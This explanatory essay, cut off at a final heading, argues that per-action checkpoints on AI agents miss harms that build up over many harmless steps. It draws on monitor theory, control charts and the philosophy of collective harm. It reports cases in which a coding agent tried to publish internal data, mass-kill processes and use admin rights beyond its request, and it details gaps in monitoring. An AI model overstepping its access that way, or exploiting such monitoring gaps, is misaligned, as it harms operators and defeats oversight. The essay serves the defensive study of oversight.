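# Harms that no check on single AI actions can catch

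## What a check on each action is and what it assumes

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as running commands, filling in forms, sending messages, buying things and changing records. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so companies that sell agents add checks. Before the agent deletes a file or spends money, for example, a rule, another model or a person must approve the action. These checks prevent many accidents, but they can miss serious harm that comes from actions that don't look dangerous when the agent takes them.

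An *action* is a single thing an AI system does that a reviewer could allow or refuse, such as a reply, a purchase, a database query or a file change. A *per-action checkpoint* is a human or automatic review that allows, blocks or escalates each action just before the system takes it. A *high-stakes action* is one that could by itself cause serious or irreversible harm. Wiping a hospital's only copy of its records is therefore a high-stakes action, but buying a box of toner isn't, regardless of how many boxes the hospital already has.

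### How a checkpoint works

The agent proposes an action, the checkpoint classifies it, and the action then goes ahead, stops, or waits for someone with more authority. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a manual page for a software development platform, describes one of the simplest versions. Administrators set each of the agent's tools to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny". By default, tools that only read run without asking, while tools that write or delete make the agent pause until the user approves or rejects the action in a permission prompt, shown as a card. Cloudscape Design System (2025), a guide for interface designers, adds more friction as the risk rises, so the user also has to enter a confirmation for an irreversible action.

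Other checkpoints combine several kinds of review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. Fixed rules first allow file reads, searches, and edits inside the project folder, which version control can reverse. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to allow the pending one. If the classifier refuses, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. The check is "per-action" because it decides on a single pending action, even though the classifier also receives earlier commands.

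A spending limit is a numerical check on an agent's purchases. In Visa's example, a shopper tells an agent to buy some shoes for no more than $100, and the card network checks each purchase the agent initiates against the shopper's rules. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the user must pass a security check for every purchase. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Checking a per-purchase limit requires only the details of that purchase, while checking a monthly limit also requires a running total.

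Guidance on where to put checkpoints is fairly uniform. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's information and media regulator, asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions and for irreversible steps such as permanent deletion, payments and outgoing messages. It also asks for approval of unusual behaviour and of any action the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. It also offers a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make another decision.

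### What the checks do well

Checkpoints work best on actions whose whole effect comes at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists three that the classifier stopped inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Large payments are similar. In each case, the request names its target or amount, that one request would cause the damage, and refusing it leaves things as they were.

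Anthropic also tested the classifier on commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, and it blocked 89% of them. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of those under the classifier and 6.3% of those under manual approval. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in the users and their work may explain part of that gap. Both results still suggest that the classifier is effective, and the argument that follows does not assume that checkpoints work poorly.

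There is also reason to expect the checking to stay manageable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single requests by an agent to use a piece of software) and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, or about 8,000 calls, which is few enough to scrutinize closely. But the study scored each call in isolation, and Anthropic notes that it could not reconstruct how single actions build up into longer sequences, so the 0.8% figure doesn't measure how much harm the other 99.2% do in combination.

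### Four assumptions

A per-action checkpoint would be enough to prevent serious harm if four things were true:

1. Every serious harm contains a high-stakes action.
2. That action is recognisable when the agent proposes it.
3. The reviewer sees it and judges it well.
4. Stopping it stops the harm.

Designers seldom argue for the first assumption, because it is built into the threat model. A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. Anthropic's account of auto mode starts from a dangerous action and gives four reasons why an agent might take it. The agent may be overeager, it may make an honest mistake, instructions planted in a web page or file may have hijacked it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. For all four, Anthropic writes, "the defense is to block the action". This threat model is sensible for a coding agent, because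 the most harmful things it does tend to be single commands, but it leaves out harms that involve no dangerous action.

The second assumption, recognition, depends on context as well as on the action. OpenAI describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which a check on vendors and amounts can't detect.

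The third assumption has two separate parts, that the action reaches a reviewer and that the reviewer makes a good decision. According to course slides from UT Austin, the approval must cover the exact effect the reviewer evaluated, including its targets, values and timing, so "approve deployment" alone is not enough. Reviewers may not read even a complete prompt carefully. Anthropic found that 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the same dangerous commands given to the classifier.

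On the fourth, OpenAI concedes a limit in its own guidance. An agent that summarises customer cases may need approval to send a message, but if approval is withheld, the agent has still read sensitive records, and their contents could still get out through other permitted paths.

Each assumption depends on the one before it. If a harm involves no high-stakes action, there is no such action to recognise or for the reviewer to judge, and refusing any single action would not help.

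### An agent in a benefits office

Suppose a city benefits office gives an AI agent four jobs: ordering supplies, answering residents' letters, looking up records for caseworkers and recommending decisions on claims. A manager must approve orders above $200, a clerk approves every reply before it goes out, and a caseworker signs off on every decision. Lookups need no approval, as under GitLab's defaults. OpenAI sets its workplace agents to require human approval for actions that write or change something. The figures below are invented.

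The agent places 30 orders each working day, at an average of $150, for things the office could plausibly use. Over 250 working days that comes to $1,125,000. The money comes out of the same budget as emergency grants, which run out in the autumn. This breaks the first assumption, since no single order could cause serious harm. Even the order that empties the account isn't high-stakes, because it is for envelopes, like hundreds before it, and refusing it would save $150 and restore none of the grants.

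Over the year the agent replies to 20,000 residents who qualify for support. Every letter is accurate and polite, but the agent has settled on a wording that opens with the long list of documents and the possibility of refusal. As a result, 3% of the readers, or 600 households, give up on a claim they would otherwise have made. This could happen without anyone intending it, since the wording may have spread because it produced fewer follow-up questions. Losing housing support is a serious harm for a family, so one can argue that some of these letters were high-stakes actions and that the first assumption still holds. But the second assumption fails, because the clerk can't tell which letters will make their readers give up when those 600 look just like the other 19,400.

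A caseworker asks for help preparing a meeting, and the agent consults an address record, a school transfer and a claim for travel costs. Each lookup is routine, but together they reveal that a resident has moved into a refuge to escape a violent partner, and roughly where the refuge is. If the agent then proposes to email a summary, a reviewer may well refuse, but the inference is already in the agent's working notes, available to any colleague who asks the right question. This violates the fourth assumption and puts the third in doubt, since the lookups never reached a reviewer.

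**The checking.** In January the caseworker reads every recommended decision in full. By June she reads one in ten and approves the rest in batches, and by December the office has moved most of her hours to other work. A wrongly refused claim is still a high-stakes action, and the file still contains enough for a reader to recognise the error, but the third assumption has failed through *organisational drift*, a gradual change in an organisation's habits, skills or standards that nobody decided on as a whole. A similar decline in case-by-case approval is common. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so fewer approvals need not mean less oversight, but the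 benefits office has no comparable second form of oversight.

### Where the harm becomes visible

A broken assumption explains why a checkpoint failed, but whether a better checkpoint would have succeeded depends on where the evidence of harm can be found.

Sometimes the evidence of harm is available at a single step, but the reviewer doesn't have it. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screens, consists of tasks like this. In every task, a careful human reader would judge the user's instruction and each screen harmless on their own, but harmful when taken together. To recognize the harm, the agent has to combine a fact about a person with a fact about an object. In the benefits office, one screen might record a resident's nut allergy and another the contents of a food parcel. The risk in *SEAM* falls on one irreversible step, the final confirmation,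 after a workflow of 10 to 12 steps across two applications. A reviewer who had both facts at that point could prevent the harm by refusing. The failure is due to missing information, and better prompts can fix it.

The orders are different because a reviewer could know everything about order number 4,000 and still have no reason to refuse it. The harm shows only in the total across the system's history. *PASTABench* (2026) observes that existing guard models, the classifiers that screen agents' behaviour, typically process decisions independently, which makes risks that build up from harmless steps hard to detect. A running total would show the spending at once if the records could be joined. But if the agent buys from forty suppliers, each supplier's records show only a few small sales. A proposal in Fortune (2026) would attach a shared task reference to every purchase, so that scattered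 records could be traced to one job and one limit. The lookups are also in this category, at least until someone acts on what they reveal, because each of the three queries is unremarkable and only the combination identifies the refuge.

A check that reviews the whole history can still make the first assumption. *StepGuard* (2026) instructs the judge of a complete run to name "the first or primary unsafe agent-action step" if the run is unsafe. That is reasonable when the harm is a deleted database, but any answer would be arbitrary when the harm comes from 7,500 orders of $150.

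The effects of the replies and the loosened checking appear in people and institutions. The *trajectory* of an AI system is the whole sequence of its actions, including their order, timing and effects on people and institutions. Technical work often uses the word more narrowly. In *HINTBench* (2026), a trajectory is a record of the system's set-up, the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the results its tools return. Such a record would contain all 20,000 letters but nothing about the 600 households, because a claim that nobody files returns no result. To find them, the office would have to compare how many eligible people applied before and after it began using the agent, or ask residents.

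No check on single actions, however well informed, can catch a harm that shows only in the history or only in people and institutions. These two kinds of harm need different remedies. Giving a monitor more memory would help with the orders, though how much it can help is partly a mathematical question. More memory would not help with the 600 households, and it would help with the caseworker's loss of attention only if the office also kept records about the caseworker. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. In this office, those records would have shown the change by June, while the agent's own log would have shown a year of approved decisions.

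## What a monitor that watches actions can and cannot enforce

Computer scientists worked out much of what a monitor can enforce before anyone attached one to an AI agent. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way, and so does a checkpoint on an agent. Schneider argued that also letting the mechanism refuse one step and allow the program to try another doesn't change which rules it can enforce.

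The analysis assumes that the monitor can store a record of the whole run so far and identifies every step correctly. The monitor lacks only information about what the program will do next and what the program would have done in other circumstances, but it cannot enforce some rules without that information.

### Rules that halting can enforce

A monitor can enforce the rule that a program must not send anything after it has read a secret file. It needs one bit of memory to record whether the program has read the file. Until then, the monitor allows every step. After that, it halts any attempt to send. A run that goes "read, calculate, send" breaks the rule at the third step, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation.

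A rule of this kind is a *safety property*. Every run that breaks it does so within some finite number of steps, after which no continuation can repair the damage. Schneider proved that a monitor that watches one run and halts it can enforce only safety properties. The proof has three steps:

1. The monitor observes a single run. The rule must therefore sort runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones individually, without comparing them with other runs.
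2. The monitor doesn't know the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt it immediately, because the program might stop there. The rule can't allow later steps to redeem a bad beginning.
3. The monitor can only halt a run at some particular step. Every unacceptable run must therefore become unacceptable after finitely many steps.

Together, these conditions define a safety property. *Execution Monitoring*, a set of course slides from Aarhus University, includes a rule that fails the second condition. The rule requires a program to copy every public output to a secret channel. Just after an output, the run breaks the rule, but the program could still comply by making the copy in its next step. A monitor that halted programs at that point would also stop those that were about to comply.

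A monitor is even less able to enforce a promise that something will eventually happen. Suppose the benefits office from the previous section adopts the rule that every claimant eventually gets a decision. After a hundred days without one, the decision could still come the next day, so no finite stretch of the record breaks the rule. Computer scientists call this a *liveness property*, a rule that any finite run could still go on to satisfy. Halting the agent would not help, since a halted agent decides nothing. The office could replace "eventually" with "within 30 days", which makes the rule a safety property, because a thirty-first day without a decision breaks it. Even then, the monitor may be unable to enforce the rule, for a reason involving clocks that is explained below.

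### Limits on what an observer can infer

The agent in the benefits office could work out from three routine lookups that a resident had moved into a refuge. Suppose the office wants a rule that nobody can learn from the agent's answers who lives there. A colleague asks for a resident's address, and the agent replies that it has none to give. This reply reveals nothing about the refuge if the agent gives it for everyone who has recently moved, but it reveals that the resident is in the refuge if the agent gives it only for people there. The record of the conversation is identical in both cases, so a monitor that watches one run can't distinguish them without knowing what the agent would have replied about other residents.

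Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) gave such rules a general form. An ordinary rule, or *trace property*, is a set of acceptable runs, and a system obeys it if all of the system's runs are in the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all runs it could produce. The paper's main example is noninterference, which requires that for every run there is another possible run without the secret inputs in which an outsider observes the same events. Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* describes the same kind of test, comparing the outputs that result from different values of a secret.

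One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples shows why approving runs one at a time can't work. On any run, a program can print 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies the rule that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret, because both 0 and 1 are always possible. A second program always prints the secret bit. Every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, so a monitor that passes all the runs of the acceptable program must also pass all the runs of the leaky one.

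Like secrecy, a limit on the average response time across all runs is a hyperproperty, since one slow response is fine if the others are fast enough. A rule that the agent's wording of the office's letters must not lower the share of eligible residents who apply is similar. It compares the share who apply under one wording with the share who would have applied under another, and no single letter keeps or breaks it.

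What counts as a run is partly a design choice, however. If the agent starts a fresh session every morning, with a fresh monitor, its yearly spending is spread across 250 separate runs. If the office joins the sessions into one record, a single monitor can limit the yearly total. Joining the records helps much less with the rules about the refuge and the letters, because those rules depend on runs that never took place.

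A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule in place of the one it can't enforce. For example, the ban on sending after reading prevents leaks through sending, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Schneider points out that monitors sold as preventing information flow work this way, and that the strictest such rule forbids every run. The theorem rules out exact enforcement, so the practical question is how much harmless work a stricter rule would block. If an agent's job is to look up confidential records to answer people, a ban on answering after a lookup would block nearly all of its harmless work.

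### What memory adds

A *memoryless check*, such as the office's $200 approval limit, judges an action without using any record of earlier actions. A *history-based check* also considers earlier actions by the same system.

Memoryless checks enforce strictly less than monitors with memory, as the secret file example shows. A memoryless check must treat every identical attempt to send in the same way. If it allows sending, a program can read the file and then send. If it forbids sending, it blocks programs that never opened the file. Forbidding reading also blocks too much, because the rule permits a program to read the file as long as it doesn't send afterwards.

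Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, extended this into a ranking of monitors by the information they keep. If one monitor can tell apart all the histories that another can, and more, it can enforce strictly more rules. Memoryless monitors are at the bottom, and monitors that keep the full sequence of events are at the top. Monitors that remember which events have occurred, but not their order, are in between. They can enforce the "Chinese Wall" rule in consulting, which lets a consultant start with any client but, after opening one bank's files, not open a competitor's. The monitor only needs to remember which files the consultant has opened.

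Such a list isn't enough when a rule depends on the order of events. Fong considers a rule that permits only the sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their beginnings. After two steps the list contains *a* and *b* either way, so the monitor can't determine whether *c* or *d* should come next. The list also doesn't show how many times an event happened. If every order for envelopes looks the same in the record, the list is the same after 7,500 orders as after one. Fong notes that stamping each event with its position in the sequence removes the disadvantage. What a monitor can enforce therefore depends on what goes into the record as well as on how much of the record the monitor keeps.

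A monitor does not need to remember the full sequence of the office's orders. "The agent's orders never exceed $20,000 in a month" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by keeping a running total that it resets each month. The order it refuses will be as harmless as all the others, so the office has to set the cap well below the level at which the grants run out. A halting monitor can prevent harm that builds up through purchases, but only if it keeps some memory of past orders.

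### Holding actions back, and events nobody can stop

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analysed monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. Such a monitor can simulate carrying out the program's requests while holding them in a queue, then release the queue once the whole sequence satisfies the rule. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

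One possible rule is that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce it. A monitor that queues the program's actions can, by holding them all until the program requests the audit. If the program never requests it, none of its actions reach the outside world, so the rule holds.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that the queue works for a large class of rules, which they call infinite renewal properties. Under these rules, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to points where everything so far is in order. The proof also requires that the monitor can compute whether a finite run is in order and that doing nothing is acceptable. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens falls outside the class, because a program could always open the next file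 before closing the last. It would eventually close each file, but some file would always be open, so the monitor could never safely release the queue.

The method also requires actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample, since a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. The benefits office could hold a week's orders for envelopes until somebody checked the total. It could hold the letters too, but it would learn nothing by waiting, because residents can't react to a letter they haven't received.

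*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and compares two rules. The first forbids logging in for three units of time after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can block the login, so it can enforce the rule. The second requires a delivery within three units of time after a request. This rule is violated when the clock ticks for the fourth time without a delivery, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. Both rules are safety properties, so being a safety property isn't enough to make a rule enforceable, as Schneider had already noticed for deadlines.

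Basin and colleagues showed that, apart from technical requirements that the check be computable and that an empty run be acceptable, a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if every violation comes about through an action that the monitor could have prevented. They also showed that an algorithm can test whether this holds for any rule that a finite-state machine can express, although the test may take a lot of computation. No algorithm can decide this in general for rules that need the kind of unlimited memory found in a stack.

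The office's 30-day deadline fails this condition because the monitor can't stop the deadline from passing. A rule that the grants account must never drop below $50,000 also fails if caseworkers draw on the same account, because one of their withdrawals may break the rule. The letters are a harder case because the harm happens when a resident decides to give up, and the monitor can neither prevent nor observe that decision.

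### Testing each observation or keeping a running sum

Schneider's theorem is about rules that a run either keeps or breaks. Many slow harms appear instead as a change in a rate that already varies from day to day. Quality engineers in factories have the same problem when a machine begins to drift, and they have measured how much using past observations helps detect the change.

A *Shewhart chart* tests each observation on its own. It raises an alarm when one lies more than three standard deviations from the normal average, the standard deviation being a measure of the usual spread. A *CUSUM chart*, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess instead:

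S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest observation, measured in standard deviations above the normal average, and k is an allowance that the chart subtracts from each observation. The chart raises an alarm when the sum S_t goes above a threshold h. It resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long quiet period can't offset a later excess.

If the average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the Shewhart chart's upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new average. If the observations follow a normal distribution, about 2.28% then fall outside the limits, which gives an average of one alarm every 1/0.0228, or about 44, observations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, each observation adds an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the CUSUM chart's running sum, so the sum needs roughly ten observations to reach 5. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase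 II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives 43.89 observations for the Shewhart chart and 10.38 for the CUSUM chart. Its figures are for charts that detect falls as well as rises, which the CUSUM chart does with a second sum.

| Lasting shift in the average (standard deviations) | Average observations to an alarm, testing each one | Average observations to an alarm, running sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
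| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The running sum achieves this speed while raising fewer false alarms. When there is no shift, it raises one every 465 observations on average, compared with one every 370 for the Shewhart chart.

The same chapter works through a series of simulated measurements with a normal average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. They could be the office's daily spending in hundreds of dollars. After the seventh measurement the average rises to about 56.5. The rounded figures from there are:

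| Observation | Value | Standard deviations above 50 | Running sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

At observation 8, for example, the sum is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. The sum passes 5 at observation 12, five observations after the change. The Shewhart limits are 35 and 65, and none of the 15 values crosses them. The highest value, 60.7, is at observation 4, before the change, so anyone who looked only for the most suspicious day would have picked a normal one.

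Keeping a running sum helps less when a shift is very large or very small. The Shewhart chart detects a jump of three standard deviations slightly faster, so engineers often run both charts together. This fits the record of checkpoints on AI agents, which do best against single large actions. The running sum is also slow to detect very small shifts. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, a post by the statistics software maker JMP, puts the wait for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation at 139 observations, against 281 for a chart that tests each observation singly. A shift that small is less than the allowance k, so on average the sum doesn't rise, and it crosses the threshold only through a run of chance high values.

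A smaller k would help, but the chart would react more slowly to large shifts. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a chart with k set to half the expected shift detects that shift fastest among all charts with the same false alarm rate. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how large a change matters.

The statistics are consistent with the theorem, because "the running sum never exceeds 5" is itself a safety property, and a monitor that stores one number can enforce it by halting the agent. But the office cares whether spending has really gone up, and the sum is only evidence of that. The evidence also takes time to collect. Ten observations take two working weeks if the office adds up its spending daily, and two and a half years if it does so quarterly.

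### Both results need a recorded quantity

Schneider's monitor can enforce the ban on sending only if the rule covers every way of sending. He warns that there may be many, some deep in the system, and that the designer has to find them all. The CUSUM chart depends just as much on what is measured. If the office charted the price of each order, it would miss the excess, because the orders would still average $150. The excess would appear in the number of orders or the daily total.

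The textbook figures also assume that the engineer knows the normal average and spread from a period when the process was working properly. If an agent overspends from its first day, there is no such period. If the office took the agent's first three months as normal, the overspending would become the baseline, and the chart would raise an alarm only if the overspending increased.

Purchases are easy to measure once the office has combined the suppliers' records, because each one has a price. Lookups have no obvious unit of measurement. Privacy budgets, which cap how much a series of answers may reveal, are an attempt to supply one. For the letters, the monitor would need to count the claims that residents never made, which are not in the agent's log.

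## Many harmless steps that add up to serious harm

*Accumulation* is the growth of a harm through many contributions, none of which is serious alone. A monitor that keeps a running sum can catch such a harm if it adds up the right quantity, and choosing that quantity requires knowing how the harm accumulates. Accumulation takes at least four forms.

### Four forms of accumulation

In a *simple sum*, every step adds the same small amount. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, whose 1975 essay on such cases appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), gives the example that leaving a heater on during a power shortage may prolong the shortage for everyone by a hundredth of a second. If 360,000 households do the same, the shortage lasts an hour longer. Each household that switches its heater off shortens the shortage by a hundredth of a second, whatever the others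 do.

When a harm has a *threshold*, the steps do nothing until together they pass a limit, and then all of the harm happens at once. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a village that lives off a lake. Suppose the fish recover each year as long as 5,000 are left, and 5,040 would be left if everyone kept to a quota. Forty villagers can each take one extra fish and the stock will still recover. If forty-one do, the stock collapses and the village loses its living. Taking any one of those forty-one fish would have been harmless if one of the others had been left in the lake.

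In a *combination*, parts that are harmless separately cause harm together. One task in *SEAM*, the benchmark for computer-using agents, involves a hot tub kept at 40 °C and a client, Mei, who is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Booking the tub for Mei is dangerous, but a check that scored the tub and her client record separately for danger and added the scores would get 0, because neither is dangerous on its own.

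*Feedback* makes each step larger than the one before. Glover calls such processes spirals and gives the example of a currency. When fewer people buy it, confidence falls, so even fewer people buy it. Suppose the agent in the benefits office estimates what the office needs from last week's purchases and adds 2% to be safe. An order of $1,000 a week grows to about $2,800 after a year and $7,800 after two. A reviewer who compares each order with the previous one sees a 2% rise every time.

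### Whether the steps are really harmless

These steps may not be harmless, and philosophers have argued about the question for fifty years. Glover's best-known case is a raid on a village. A hundred armed bandits find a hundred villagers at lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week the bandits return with moral qualms. They realize that each plate holds 100 beans and that the pleasure of eating a single bean is too small to notice. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager.

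Glover concluded that an effect too small to notice still counts. Under his *principle of divisibility*, if it takes a hundred acts like mine to cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that each bandit's share is 100 beans, or one lunch, the same as in the previous week.

The principle covers harms that come in degrees, so it doesn't apply to elections, where a vote that leaves the winner unchanged has no effect on the result. Glover was inclined to think that if only one person in the country leaves a heater on, that person does no harm, because the total never becomes noticeable. He saw nothing paradoxical in this, since the harm an act does can depend on what other people do. Two identical purchases that reach a checkpoint can therefore differ in harmfulness because of events that appear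 in neither request.

Pain makes the problem harder, because it is unclear whether pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but after a thousand turns the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

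An AI agent that places 7,500 orders is like a torturer before the reorganisation. The same agent takes every step, so a check on its history can find the pattern. The torturers after the reorganisation are like a thousand agents at a thousand companies, each of which takes one step that affects the same people. Each agent's history then contains a single harmless action, so only someone who pools the records can find the pattern.

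Parfit points out that two natural beliefs about pain can't both be true. One is that pain can't get worse unless the sufferer could notice. The other is that if each stage is no worse than the one before it, the last is no worse than the first. Together they imply that a thousand unnoticeable increases leave the victim no worse off, which is absurd. Parfit's solution is that people can mind a pain slightly more without being able to tell. Each torturer then causes a thousand tiny harms, which add up to as much suffering as before. Anyone who denies that unnoticeable increases are harms has to accept that a set of acts can make someone's pain much worse even though no single act makes it worse. On either view, a reviewer can't dismiss an action just because nobody would notice its effects.

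But Parfit preferred not to argue that the torturers act wrongly because of the tiny harms each one causes. Many people think it is not wrong to press the button once if only one torturer comes to work and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Parfit was inclined to disagree, but he thought it less controversial to say that each torturer acts wrongly by knowingly joining a group that together causes great suffering. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, finds this incomplete because a torturer whose button press makes no difference can reply that he doesn't belong to the group that makes the difference, and Parfit needs to explain why he does.

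*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a case in which one person, rather than a group, takes all the steps. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting delivers slightly more current than the last, but the difference is too small to feel. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never go back. At every setting he has good reason to take one more step. At the end he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to be rid of the device.

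It is obvious that he should stop somewhere, and hard to explain why he should stop at any particular setting. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, discusses three explanations:

- He should make a plan at the start, such as stopping at 300, and keep to it. White objects that a man who never made a plan and ended up at 1,000 has also gone wrong, although he broke no plan.
- Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the whole pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice is. The man wants a life without too much pain, which is a vague aim. It requires him to refuse at some point, but there is no particular week in which he must.
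- White's own proposal judges each choice by a plan that it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the man adopted it.

On White's view, a manager at the benefits office would have grounds to refuse an order for envelopes in August even if nobody had set a yearly cap in January. The order is no different from the ones she approved in July, so her grounds come from a sensible plan for the whole year.

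Quinn also lets the man try out different settings at the start of each week. He feels no difference between 600 and 599, but he feels a large one between 600 and 0. A checkpoint that compares each action only with the one before it misses this accumulated change. Designers could fix that by keeping a record of the starting point for comparison.

### Kagan's argument that some step makes the difference

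Kagan denies that harmless steps can ever add up to harm. His main example is a butcher who sells chickens and orders a new crate of 25 each time 25 have sold. Most purchases have no effect on the chicken farm. One in 25 causes the farm to raise another 25 birds in bad conditions. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens have sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 birds' worth of suffering:

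1/25 × 25 = 1

The expected harm is the suffering of one bird, the same as if the butcher ordered a single chicken after every purchase. The shopper doesn't need to know the size of the crate. If it holds T chickens, a purchase has about a 1 in T chance of triggering an order that harms T birds, so the expected harm is still about one bird.

Kagan then adds a small correction that if the day's sales come to 67, no buyer made a difference, not even the one who bought the fiftieth chicken. Without any one of them, sales would have been 66 and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. If sales come to exactly 50, every buyer made a difference. A buyer therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, and for someone who has no idea of the total, the chance of that is again 1 in 25. The chance would be zero for a shopper who somehow knew that exactly 66 other people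 were buying, and Kagan accepts that such a shopper would do no harm.

The torturers seem to be a different kind of case, since no single turn of the dial appears to cause anything the victim can feel, but Kagan argues that some turns must make the pain worse. Suppose someone asks the victim at every setting, "Are you in pain?" The answer is no at 0 and yes at 1,000, so it must change between some pair of neighbouring settings. The change may be slight, such as the victim reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. But Kagan argues that a different report of how something feels is evidence of a different feeling.

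A line of arithmetic expresses the general argument. Let H(n) be the harm after n steps. Then the total harm after N steps is the sum of what each step adds:

H(N) − H(0) = [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(N) − H(N−1)]

If the total is greater than zero, at least one of the brackets must be too. The average bracket is the total divided by N, so someone who has no idea which step they are taking should expect to cause that much harm.

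### Nefsky's objection

The arithmetic requires H(n) to have a definite value at every step, and Nefsky disputes that it always does. She calls the disputed cases "nontriggering". Vance (2025), who draws on her account, holds that in the torturers' case there is no fact of the matter about when the victim's pain increases.

Someone who watches grains of sand being added one at a time, and has to say after each whether there is a heap yet, will change their answer at some grain. That doesn't mean this grain turned the sand into a heap. Likewise, the victim's first hesitant answer might show only that a person who starts with "no" and ends with "yes" has to switch somewhere.

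The dispute is unresolved. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but didn't show that its conclusion is false. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a reply to Nefsky, argues that the puzzling cases are misdescribed. It claims that either many steps each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and that the expected harm of a step is much the same in both cases.

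Nefsky has another objection, which applies even where there are clear thresholds. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she draws on Mark Budolfson's work on buffers in supply chains. A shop or supplier with a buffer of stock can absorb one sale more or less, so a shopper who knows about the buffer may be confident that a purchase is far from any threshold. The chance of making a difference is then much smaller than the average suggests. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) uses this kind of problem to reject the expected-harm reply altogether.

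Buffers weaken the case against a particular shopper more than they weaken the calculation of average harm per purchase. If some purchases account for less than the average harm, others must account for more, because the total is the same. The average is still correct for someone who oversees all the purchases.

### Charging each action its share

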